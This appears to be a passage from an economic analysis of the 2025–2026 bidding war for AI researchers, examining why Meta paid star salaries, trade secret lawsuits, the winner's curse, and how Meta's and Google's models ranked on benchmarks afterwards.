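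Both arguments do more to explain why Meta could afford these offers than why it had to make them. A buyer will accept a high price for an input that makes up a small share of its costs, but the price will only be high if good substitutes are scarce. Electricians who wire data centres also work beside billions of dollars of chips, but nobody offers them $100 million because other electricians can do the same work. The explanation therefore depends on how much better the top researchers are than the next few hundred, and neither man gave a figure.

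If Zuckerberg's plan required 60 researchers at $20 million a year each, the team would cost $1.2 billion a year. To break even on a research budget of $10 billion, it would have to make that budget 12% more useful than a cheaper team would. That is demanding but not absurd, because a single improvement in chip utilisation can be worth more. If all 60 were paid at Matt Deitke's rate, the required improvement would be 37.5%.

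### What a recruit brings besides future ideas

The eK formula best fits hiring for a person's future ideas and judgement. Firms also hire people to gain what they learned at a rival, to keep them away from that rival, and to attract other recruits.

The Chinese labs talk quite openly about know-how. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that Wallstreetcn carried, reports that companies are bidding for "recipes", researchers' word for a model's size, data mixture, training route and the tricks that matter. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or even more than 100 million (about $14 million), so a recruit who already knows which route fails can save a lot of money. One headhunter estimated that 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. Late in 2024, Zhou Chang, who had led pretraining at Alibaba for models that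 handle both images and text, joined ByteDance for pay on the order of 10 million yuan a year. The report credits him with the rapid progress behind ByteDance's video model, Seedance, but this is only an anecdote, since ByteDance had plenty of other staff and chips.

When a firm hires several people from the same rival, their know-how overlaps in a way that their talent does not. The first recruit from a rival's pretraining team can explain the training recipe, and the fifth mostly repeats it, unless the rival divides its secrets so finely that each person knows a different part. A firm that wants only the recipe therefore has reason to pay very well for one or two people, but not for more. Meta hired at least ten people from OpenAI, so it presumably wanted more than the recipe.

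Court cases give some outside evidence. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of company stock, resigned three days later, and admitted in writing that he had taken secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to bring to OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI too. Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that OpenAI had targeted people who knew its source code and methods for launching data centres quickly.

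Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI twice. In February 2026, she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. In June, she dismissed the case permanently because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

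That reasoning makes hiring more attractive. A company that copies a rival's files risks a lawsuit, but it can hire the person who wrote them and benefit from what that person has learned. Documents were also at issue when Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, though that case concerned hardware, not AI models. Apple complained that OpenAI had recruited hundreds of its employees. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that California law allows such hiring, but that taking and using confidential documents would be a problem. By October the judge was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, and OpenAI offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI countersued in November, accusing Apple of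 taking OpenAI's secrets and of employment practices meant to discourage people from joining rivals, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Supplier Access, Employee and Trade-Secret Claims Against Apple* (2026) reports.

The lawsuits show that companies think they lose something valuable when people leave. They are weak evidence of how valuable it is, because a company may also sue to deter its remaining staff from leaving. The dismissals leave open whether any know-how reached OpenAI, since Lin ruled on what xAI had managed to allege about OpenAI's conduct. Trade secret theft is hard to prove in AI because a finished model seldom reveals which methods its makers used. In an ordinary case, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains, a rival starts calling the plaintiff's customers or sells a product it could not have made before.

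A firm can also gain by keeping researchers away from potential rivals. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) models an established firm that sets the wage for researchers before potential challengers decide whether to hire. A challenger hires only if its chance of success, multiplied by the profit it would make, exceeds the wage. If the profit would be $1 billion and the wage is $10 million, a challenger needs more than a 1% chance of success. If the established firm raises the wage to $100 million, a challenger needs more than a 10% chance, so the firm pays more than it otherwise would but faces fewer challengers.

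They find some support for this across American industries. Where established firms spent more on research, fewer new firms appeared, the established ones lasted longer and productivity grew more slowly. NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* summarises work by Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag, who compared inventors who joined large firms more than 21 years old with inventors who joined firms of five years or younger. Earnings rose by 12.6% more for those who joined the large firms, and their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%. The large firms may have shelved their ideas, or may just be slow.

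The clearest example in AI of trying to deny talent to a rival comes from China. An employee of one large company told 36Kr that it had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was trying to get all of them to leave. If they would not join, the company encouraged them to found start-ups and offered to find them investors. It would get no work from those people, so it could gain only by weakening the competitor. Firms can protect themselves against this. ByteDance is said to keep two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. Denying talent to one rival is also poor value when there are many, because the others benefit without paying anything, as Google and Anthropic would if Meta weakened OpenAI.

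Finally, stars attract other people, as happened at the biology departments in the study by Agrawal and colleagues. Zuckerberg offered chips as well as colleagues. He said the researchers he was recruiting wanted "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", and he promised more compute per researcher than anyone else. The Information points out that labs such as OpenAI are sometimes short of chips for developing models. A widely reported offer also shows other candidates that a company is serious, but the company's existing staff hear about it too. If one such hire leads 1,000 colleagues to negotiate an average rise of $100,000, the pay bill grows by $100 million a year, which cancels the whole gain from a researcher who improves a $10 billion budget by 1%.

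### When more money means higher pay instead of more research

Everything so far concerns a single firm, which can hire more researchers even when all firms together cannot. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from the identity that spending on researchers, E, equals their number, N, multiplied by their average wage, w. If every lab bids for the same people and N cannot change, doubling E only doubles w.

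In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) tested this with American wage data. Most research spending goes on pay, and he found that when the government spent more, scientists' wages rose significantly, especially in defence-related subjects such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Studies that counted all the extra money as extra research may therefore have overstated its effect by 30% to 50%. With an overstatement of that size, an estimated 100 units of additional research would really be between 67 and 77.

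Private employers that received no federal money had to pay the higher wages too. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers whose costs rose because federal research spending had raised the pay of electrical engineers. Universities and small start-ups are in the same position when Meta bids for AI researchers.

Fernández-Villaverde and his colleagues found that a 1% rise in the value of a field's patents brought in only 0.14% more inventors between 1970 and 2019, and 0.07% more from 1996 onwards. If the number of inventors responds to wages in the same way, the share of any extra spending that goes to hiring more people is η/(1 + η), where η is the elasticity (0.14 or 0.07). That is 12% for the whole period and under 7% for the later years, with the rest going into higher pay. Patent values are a rough stand-in for wages, so these shares are only illustrative.

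AI labs spend most of their money on computing, which limits the distortion. If staff account for a tenth of costs, doubling their pay raises total costs by 10%. But chips can be scarce too, and then some of the extra spending goes to higher chip prices.

There is still a case for bidding wars. Lehr (2026), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, estimates that American employers' power to hold down inventors' wages by hiring fewer of them reduces US economic growth by 0.12 percentage points a year. If AI researchers used to earn less than they were worth, part of the rise in pay corrected that, and the higher pay gives talented people more reason to choose the field.

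### How supply responds over the years

Economists have seen this pattern before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States suddenly wanted many more engineers and physicists. Freeman and Salzman recall that in 1959 Arrow and Capron attributed such shortages to rapid shifts in demand. Wages rise first, and then the higher wages bring in more people.

How long this takes depends on training. Romer estimates that a doctorate takes four to eight years after a first degree. Students can also only respond to wages they know about. Romer had an assistant ask 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information. None sent figures on the distribution of its graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools did so at once. Lack of information about pay is much less of a problem in AI because newspapers report the offers.

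High pay can also shorten training too much. Chinese companies now pay some doctoral interns 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day (more than $700), about half what such interns earned in a month two years earlier. One master's student earning 5,000 yuan a day told 36Kr that he wanted to graduate that year because he had a job waiting at 3 million yuan. He will join the supply of researchers sooner, but perhaps with less depth than longer training would have given him.

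Researchers who migrate add to one country's supply and often reduce another's. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead ByteDance's research group, and Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu and others from Silicon Valley by offering them whole teams to run. Moves like these don't increase the world's supply, but a gifted student who leaves a country with no frontier lab does add to it, because that student would otherwise have had no chance to work on large models.

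Physicists, mathematicians and quantitative traders can move into AI research faster than students can qualify, and most already know the mathematics. But they lack experience training a model on 10,000 chips, which only a few companies can provide. The labs therefore produce much of the scarcest talent themselves, and its supply depends on how many people they let work on their largest training runs. The best reason to expect star pay to fall eventually may be that each new generation of models leaves more people who know how to build one, although the methods they know also go out of date.

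Fernández-Villaverde's team found that a field's slow response to pay in the short run does not reliably predict a slow response in the long run. In their model, high wages today draw more researchers into the field later, and these newcomers eventually become a competitive threat to the firms that paid the high wages.

### Whether moving people around adds anything

If the pool of researchers is fixed for a few years, bidding could still help research by moving people to where they get more done. Suppose one researcher adds 2% to the value of any compute budget and another adds 1%, and two labs have yearly budgets of $10 billion and $2 billion. With the better researcher at the small lab, the two add $140 million a year ($100 million at the big lab and $40 million at the small one). If they swap jobs, they add $220 million, so the field gains $80 million a year even though neither has learned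 anything new.

The gain disappears if the labs have equal budgets. Giant labs have nearly equal budgets, so a move from one to another would do much good only if Zuckerberg's promise of more compute per researcher were true and the increase were large. A move to a giant lab from a university with a few dozen chips could bring a much larger gain.

Bidding is also less efficient than in Gabaix and Landier's model, where the best manager always goes to the firm that can make the most use of him or her. A firm that hires to keep researchers away from rivals may win one it has little use for.

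Researchers who change jobs also spread know-how. 36Kr's reporters compare a training recipe to a dish that only a few chefs can cook. Once a star chef changes jobs, no restaurant keeps its lead for long, but more restaurants serve good food. Cheng Yean, who had been a core contributor to Z.ai's models, joined Moonshot AI in 2026. The report on Moonshot's K3 model lists him as an author, and he reportedly contributed mainly to the model's training for coding, which was one of Z.ai's strengths. Such moves help labs avoid repeating each other's expensive failures, which is probably the largest short-run benefit to the field. That benefit shrinks if labs respond by telling each employee less.

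These gains have to be weighed against the work lost when researchers move. If 20 researchers change labs and each loses three months to notice periods and unfamiliar code, the field loses five years of expert work, not counting the disruption to colleagues they left in the middle of projects. Defensive measures take up more of researchers' time. ByteDance's duplicate teams protect it against poaching, but the second team might have been working on something else.

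Professors who leave universities are the hardest case to judge. They probably have far more computing power at a company lab and get more done there. But a professor who would have trained one new PhD a year leaves the field ten researchers short after a decade, unless other professors take those students. Professors who leave also stop publishing much of their work. Joint arrangements between companies and universities reduce the loss. Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, comes from Tsinghua University, and many Tsinghua students join the company in the hope of studying under him. When a doctoral student was about to accept a rival's offer, another Chinese start-up won the student over by promising a university teaching post.

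The bidding of 2025 probably moved far more talent than it created, at least in its first year or two. Spreading know-how and hiring people who had few chips to work with do bring real gains, but neither requires nine-figure offers to people who already worked at frontier labs.

### The winner's curse

Firms may also have paid too much. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, noticed that oil companies earned poor returns on drilling rights they had won at auction. Each company estimated how much oil a tract held, and the company with the highest estimate tended to win. Even if the estimates were right on average, the winner's was usually too high, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

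Suppose a researcher is worth $100 million to any lab, and the labs' estimates are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of $40 million. If five labs bid and each is willing to go up to its own estimate, the highest estimate averages about $147 million. In an open auction, the winner pays roughly the second-highest estimate, which averages $120 million, so it overpays by about $20 million on average. With ten bidders the price averages $140 million, and with two it averages $77 million. A sensible bidder therefore lowers its limit as more rivals join, though people tend to raise theirs when everyone seems to want the same thing.

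The winner's curse is weaker when labs differ in what they can do with a researcher. A lab with twice the research compute may win because the researcher is worth twice as much there. The curse is stronger when the current employer knows more than the bidders. OpenAI, for example, has seen its researchers' failed experiments, while Meta has not. If OpenAI lets someone go without matching an offer, that is some evidence that the offer was too high, although OpenAI may just be short of money or unwilling to upset other staff. Tying pay to results or granting stock that vests slowly protects the buyer.

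A firm can know all this and overpay deliberately. Meta had fallen behind in a technology that Ng thought could replace much of what people watch on its sites. Losing $20 million on each of fifty hires would cost it $1 billion, which is small compared with its advertising business. Zuckerberg also controls the company, so he did not need to persuade other shareholders. Siegler wondered whether pay committees at Google and elsewhere would make the same judgement. They may have had little choice, because in Gabaix and Landier's model, a small fraction of firms can raise pay by a large amount at all the others if they decide to pay more, perhaps because nobody at those firms can stop it.

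## What Meta got for its money

Meta's 2025 hiring spree followed the April release of its Llama 4 models, which most reviewers considered a dud, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta later admitted that some of its published test scores came from versions of the model that it had tuned for particular tasks and never released. Critics also accused the company of training Llama 4 on the test questions. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, quotes a former Meta AI executive's reply that "we would never do that".

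Meta is probably the best available test of what star researchers can do for a company. It was clearly behind, it spent enormous sums on recruiting within a few months, and outsiders have measured its models ever since. But it changed much else at the same time, so the results alone do not show what the recruits were worth.

### A lab that kept changing shape

Alexandr Wang joined Meta as part of its purchase of 49% of Scale AI. He became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He also led TBD Lab, the group at the centre of the unit, where Andrew Tulloch worked.

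Meta reorganised again in March 2026, seven months after splitting its AI staff into four groups and before the lab had released a model. It created an applied AI engineering unit under Maher Saba, a vice president from its virtual reality division, who reported to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, rather than to Wang. An internal memo called the unit a "data engine" for improving Meta's models, but many observers thought Mark Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang, Kahn reports. According to Weiss, the changes left staff feeling whiplashed, and some of the engineers who were moved into Saba's unit found its data collection mind-numbing.

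### Muse Spark

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the hiring began. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines the results of several AI tests into its Intelligence Index. The firm's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the model 52 on the index, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 18.

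The 34-point difference overstates how much Meta improved. Maverick answered immediately, while Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, and reasoning raises scores on many of these tests. OpenAI had released a reasoning model in 2024, so Meta got part of the gain by adopting a method that was already public. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark also has an instant mode. Comparing Maverick with that mode would be fairer.

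Muse Spark's fourth place is harder to discount, because the models ranked near it were reasoning models too. It came second on a test of understanding images. It completed the whole index with 58 million output tokens (fragments of text), against 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6, so its score did not come simply from longer reasoning.

Muse Spark did worse at office work that takes many steps. On one such test, graders compare two models' work, and Artificial Analysis turns their preferences into chess-style ratings. Muse Spark's rating was 1,427, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1,648 and GPT-5.4 had 1,676. By the usual chess formula, graders would prefer Muse Spark's work to Sonnet's about 22% of the time. Muse Spark also trailed all three companies' models on a test of working through a computer's command line. Meta acknowledged weaknesses in coding and long tasks when it launched the model.

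Meta's most interesting claim was that its new pretraining method needs less than a tenth of the computing power that Llama 4 Maverick's did to reach the same capabilities. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the lab spent nine months rebuilding the method, with changes to the network's design, the training procedure and the choice of data.

Meta got this figure by training a series of small models rather than two full-sized ones. It fitted a curve showing how performance improves with computing power (a scaling law), then compared how much compute each recipe would need to reach a given level. For example, suppose a model's error is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. A recipe that needs a tenth as much compute to reach the same error would then give about 29% less error for the same compute, since 10^−0.15 is 0.71.

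Meta's tenfold saving over Llama 4 does not put it ten times ahead of other labs, because Llama 4 was a weak starting point and those labs improved during the same year. If they became three times as efficient, for example, Meta gained on them by a factor of about 3.3. Meta also said its recipe was much more efficient than the leading base models it could compare, but that comparison left out companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not release their base models.

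### From fourth place to third, and back again

Meta released improved versions quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that the August version got closer to the leaders at office work, ranking fifth on a revised form of that test. It rated 260 points above its July predecessor, enough for graders to prefer its work over the July version's about 82% of the time, but 221 points below Claude Opus 5. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported that Meta had reached the frontier. Only Anthropic had better models, though the highest-scoring version of Muse Spark 1.3 was at first available only to Meta's partners.

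In October, Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Muse Wonder Full. Meta's position looked much worse after the tests changed.

| Date in 2026 | Meta model | Score | Leading model | Its score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
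| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| Early October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |
| November, after the change | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Above 60 | More than 16 |

Artificial Analysis revises its index often, so only the gaps can be compared across rows, and only roughly. The last row also uses Muse Wonder because Muse Wonder Full has no public score on the new index. Muse Wonder Full cannot have scored above 50 in late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) listed five models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, followed by one from Google at 50.

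By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta had fallen from third-ranked lab in early September to fourth at best. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was also two points ahead of Muse Wonder.

Google's progress explains some of this, but the new tests lowered Meta's score far more than OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in early September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61. On the new index, GPT-6 Astra scored 57, a drop of 4 points. Muse Spark 1.3 now scores 37, a drop of 25, according to the firm's current profile, *Muse Spark 1.3*.

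The old index seems to have included many of the tasks Meta was best at. The biggest reason Muse Spark 1.3 rose in September was a simulated banking task, on which it ranked first among all models. The new index leaves out that task and the office-work test on which Meta had improved so much, and gives more weight to scientific research and to coding problems that the testers keep private.

None of this shows that Meta cheated. Every lab prepares its models for the kinds of task that customers and testers care about, and Meta kept third place in September when Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. But the September score seems to have made Meta's models look more broadly capable than they were. A company that had paid for general research ability, rather than just quick work on known weaknesses, would be disappointed.

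Meta worried about this too. *Muse Wonder* (2026) plots the scores of Meta's models on the kinds of task they were trained for against their scores on other kinds. Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta attributes this to the larger underlying models, whose training carries over better to new problems.

### Cheap models and a popular assistant

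Meta has done better on price. Muse Spark 1.3 cost 55 cents per test task in September, less than any other model that scored 59 or more. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that a small model Meta released in November matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies with models that no other model beats on both score and cost.

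The advantage does not extend to Meta's larger models. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task and scores 44, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 and scores 55. Low prices are also weaker evidence of good research than high scores, because Meta's huge advertising business means it can afford to sell at a loss, and Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" in July. Still, Muse Ember used roughly a third as many output tokens as Claude Haiku 5.5, a saving that does not depend on what Meta charges.

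On 8 September 2026, Meta launched an AI agent, also called Muse, which can send emails and shop online for people who give it permission. In October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in about a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. That is a quick start for a new product, but it is stronger evidence of Meta's reach than of its researchers' ability, because Meta can advertise to billions of people who already use its apps.

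### Who left

Some recruits soon left. Wired reported that at least three researchers resigned from the lab in August 2025, and that two of them returned to OpenAI after less than a month. They cannot have contributed much to Muse Spark, although they could have told Meta something useful while they were there.

Yann LeCun, one of the world's most famous AI researchers, had started Facebook's AI research lab in 2013. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to found a company. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was now spending nearly everything on them. His departure fits the finding from biology that a star can be an obstacle to people with other approaches, except that at Meta the newcomers arrived before the star left.

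Jiahui Yu, one of the four OpenAI researchers whom Meta signed on a single day in June 2025, left in August 2026. Tulloch announced his departure on 9 September, after about eleven months back at Meta. Albergotti reports that it is unclear why he left. Meta knew him better than most of its recruits. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) reports that he had worked there for 11 years before going to OpenAI in 2023.

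Meta has not said how many of its first recruits remain. The 785 research scientists who left in a year came from the whole company, so they include many who joined long before Wang. Meta also keeps hiring. Luke Metz, who co-founded Thinking Machines with Tulloch and then returned to OpenAI, joined in August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

Yu and Tulloch stayed long enough for Meta to rebuild its training methods and release several models. Those methods remain in Meta's code, so if it mainly wanted the two researchers' know-how, it may already have got most of the benefit. Their departures matter more if Meta was paying for their judgement about what to try next, which it has lost. Its 2027 models will be a better test of that loss than its 2026 models.

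### What caused the recovery

Meta began overhauling its training methods in the summer of 2025, just as the recruits and new managers arrived. It was also building enormous data centres. Because this was a single recovery at a single company, nobody can calculate how much each change contributed, but some details support one explanation more than another.

Meta's early strengths match the people it hired. Muse Spark was good at reasoning, and Trapit Bansal had helped create OpenAI's first reasoning model. Muse Spark was also good with images. Lucas Beyer and the two colleagues who came with him from Zurich had helped invent the Vision Transformer, a widely used design for models that interpret images. The recruits also moved in groups, and Groysberg's stock analysts kept up their performance only when they did the same.

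The early weaknesses are also what one would expect if people take know-how with them when they change jobs. Anthropic was especially strong in coding, and Meta had little success hiring from there.

However, Meta's office-work scores rose sharply between July and August, although no group of recruits from Anthropic had been widely reported. By then, Saba's unit had been collecting training data for several months. Much of the improvement may have come from ordinary engineers doing tedious work, so the stars shouldn't get credit for it just because they were famous.

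Health is a clearer example. More than 1,000 doctors helped Meta prepare training data, and Muse Spark scored 42.8% on a difficult test of health questions, ahead of every rival in Meta's own comparison. Money bought that result by paying for doctors' time, and any rich company could have done the same without hiring star researchers.

More computing power probably explains little of the first recovery. Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design", so the company did not catch up by training a giant model. Meta may have used many chips on the experiments behind the new recipe, but nobody outside the company can check. Computing power matters more for Muse Wonder, which Meta trained at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of electricity. But more chips did not make up for whatever else Meta lacked. Its bigger models still trailed several smaller and cheaper ones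 from OpenAI on the new index.

Reorganisation is the hardest cause to assess. Meta might have done better with its existing staff if it had given them a clean start and the same resources. The new leaders could discard old code and plans without defending past decisions, but Meta didn't need to pay a researcher $100 million for that. Still, somebody had to know what to build instead, and Meta, having just produced Llama 4, would have had trouble judging which of its own people knew.

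Some of Meta's progress also came from methods already available to everyone. In September, when Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 60. Z.ai is not known to have made offers on Meta's scale. This suggests a lab could get close to the frontier without them, although the comparison is imperfect because Z.ai had fewer chips and a different starting point.

The evidence suggests that hiring shortened Meta's recovery. Meta replaced its pretraining recipe, learned to train reasoning models, and reached fourth place in ten months, which is very fast, particularly for a company whose previous attempt had gone so wrong. Recruits who had done this work before could save Meta from many failed experiments. How many months they saved is a guess. Recruits from the same rival bring much the same recipe, so a quarter of the spending might have saved nearly as many months,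 but that is even harder to judge.

### Whether Meta bought a breakthrough

Meta's spending did let it catch up, at least for a while. The company went from a failed model to the third-ranked lab in about seventeen months. Its fall after the tests changed in October makes this look less impressive, but even Muse Wonder's score of 44 is far closer to the frontier than Llama 4 was, as far as anyone can compare them.

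None of Meta's models has led the overall index, though several have come first on individual tests. In October, for instance, Muse Wonder Full had the best score on a test of professional questions about long PDF documents, with a third of its answers correct on every point.

The lab has published a few ideas that could count as new. The most interesting is what it calls thought compression. During reinforcement learning, Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised it for thinking too long. At first it improved by reasoning for longer. Then the penalty took effect, and the model learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens. After that its reasoning grew longer again, and it solved harder problems.

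This is a useful observation about how training proceeds, but labs had penalised long reasoning before. Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel, is also a version of something other companies sold, and Meta itself compared it with Google's Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT Pro. Active Memory and Active Focus, which Meta announced with Muse Wonder, are names for remembering what a user has said and persisting with a long task. Meta has not explained any new method behind them.

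The tenfold efficiency gain looks more like the result of many improvements that Meta made at once, most of them probably known at other labs, than of one important idea. Such an idea is still possible, because Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's design or training methods in April and would have had good reason to keep a real discovery secret. But a secret method that was much better than everyone else's should eventually have put Meta in first place, and it has not.

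There is little sign that the spending sped up the whole field. Most recruits already worked at good labs, and their old employers had to replace them. Lower prices help customers but do not give researchers new ideas. The field may have gained something on 15 October 2026, when Meta let anyone download a version called Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Outsiders can now study how Meta built it. They had other good models to study, though, and when Artificial Analysis updated its index twelve days later, the two best downloadable models were both Chinese.

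## How other labs fared that bought, lost or did without stars

Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in August 2024, mainly to get back one researcher, Noam Shazeer. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. He had left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release the chatbot he had helped build. He returned to lead its Gemini models with Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and stayed for 22 months.

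### Google's rise and fall under the same leaders

The three men led the work on Gemini 3, which came out in November 2025. Many observers thought it narrowed Google's gap with its rivals, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026). Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reports that it beat all of them. OpenAI responded by declaring an internal "code red" emergency. Google's position has since changed several times.

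| Date | Google's model | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Arguably the best in the world |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind GPT-5.2 (50) and Claude Opus 4.5 (49) |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First on the index |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Often outside the top five |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Between sixth and ninth, depending on the count |
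| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 on a revised index, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI |

The January scores come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports the February result. The June ranking comes from Kahn's *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (2026).

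Google's rise followed Shazeer's return, but other factors may also explain it. Google had merged its two AI laboratories in 2023, its co-founder Sergey Brin had come out of retirement to work on Gemini, and it designs its own AI chips. OpenAI was also having trouble with pretraining at about the same time, which made it easier to overtake.

If Gemini's leaders deserve credit for its rise, they are also partly responsible for its decline. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was delayed because AI coding had been neglected. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Shazeer was then a year into the job. Gemini had already slipped by the time he left for OpenAI in June 2026, so his departure cannot have caused the decline.

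Google's deal with Windsurf that same summer brought it a team of coding specialists, but a year later Google's models lagged well behind on tests of coding agents. Windsurf was best known for a coding product, so the people Google hired may have been good at running one without knowing how to train a model that codes well.

*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, blames Google's culture and its use of chips. It estimates that Google will sell more than a fifth of the AI chips it ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, one of Gemini's main competitors. Those sales began too late to explain the missed deadlines of early summer, but Google was already renting Anthropic hundreds of thousands of chips that the Gemini team could presumably have used.

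Some of the fall also came from a change in the tests. On 16 June 2026, two days before news of Shazeer's move, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted its index towards multi-step tasks for AI agents, where Google was weak. A later revision of the index badly hurt Meta's standing.

In August, Kan and colleagues put Google's chances of ever leading again at zero. By mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 60, ahead of anything from Meta, and Google was back among the strongest labs, though not first. It recovered after losing Shazeer, Dean, Vinyals and many others. They may deserve some of the credit, since Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Dean and Vinyals left. Even so, the recovery counts against the view that the lab depended on them.

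It is almost impossible to say whether the $2.7 billion was well spent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth more than $4 trillion, so the deal paid for itself if it raised that value by 0.07%, a change too small for any outsider to detect.

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, for about $650 million in 2014. Kan and colleagues call this the original AI acqui-hire and treat it as a warning. That seems too harsh, because DeepMind went on to produce AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and to do much of the work on Gemini. AlphaFold won Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Google had bought a laboratory that could recognise talent before it was famous, since Jumper was not a star when DeepMind hired him. He had finished his doctorate six months earlier and had no management experience when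 Hassabis chose him to lead the AlphaFold team, according to *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将* (听雨, 2026).

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, including Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder. Microsoft then took 17 months to release MAI-1-preview, the first large general-purpose model it had trained entirely by itself. The model started in thirteenth place on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Meta's new lab took ten months to reach fourth on a different ranking.

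Microsoft had less reason to hurry because it could already use OpenAI's models, and until October 2025 its contract with OpenAI kept it from pursuing human-level AI on its own. Kahn has argued that Microsoft was trying only to avoid losing the AI race. By June 2026 it was releasing cheap models and considering whether to host DeepSeek's.

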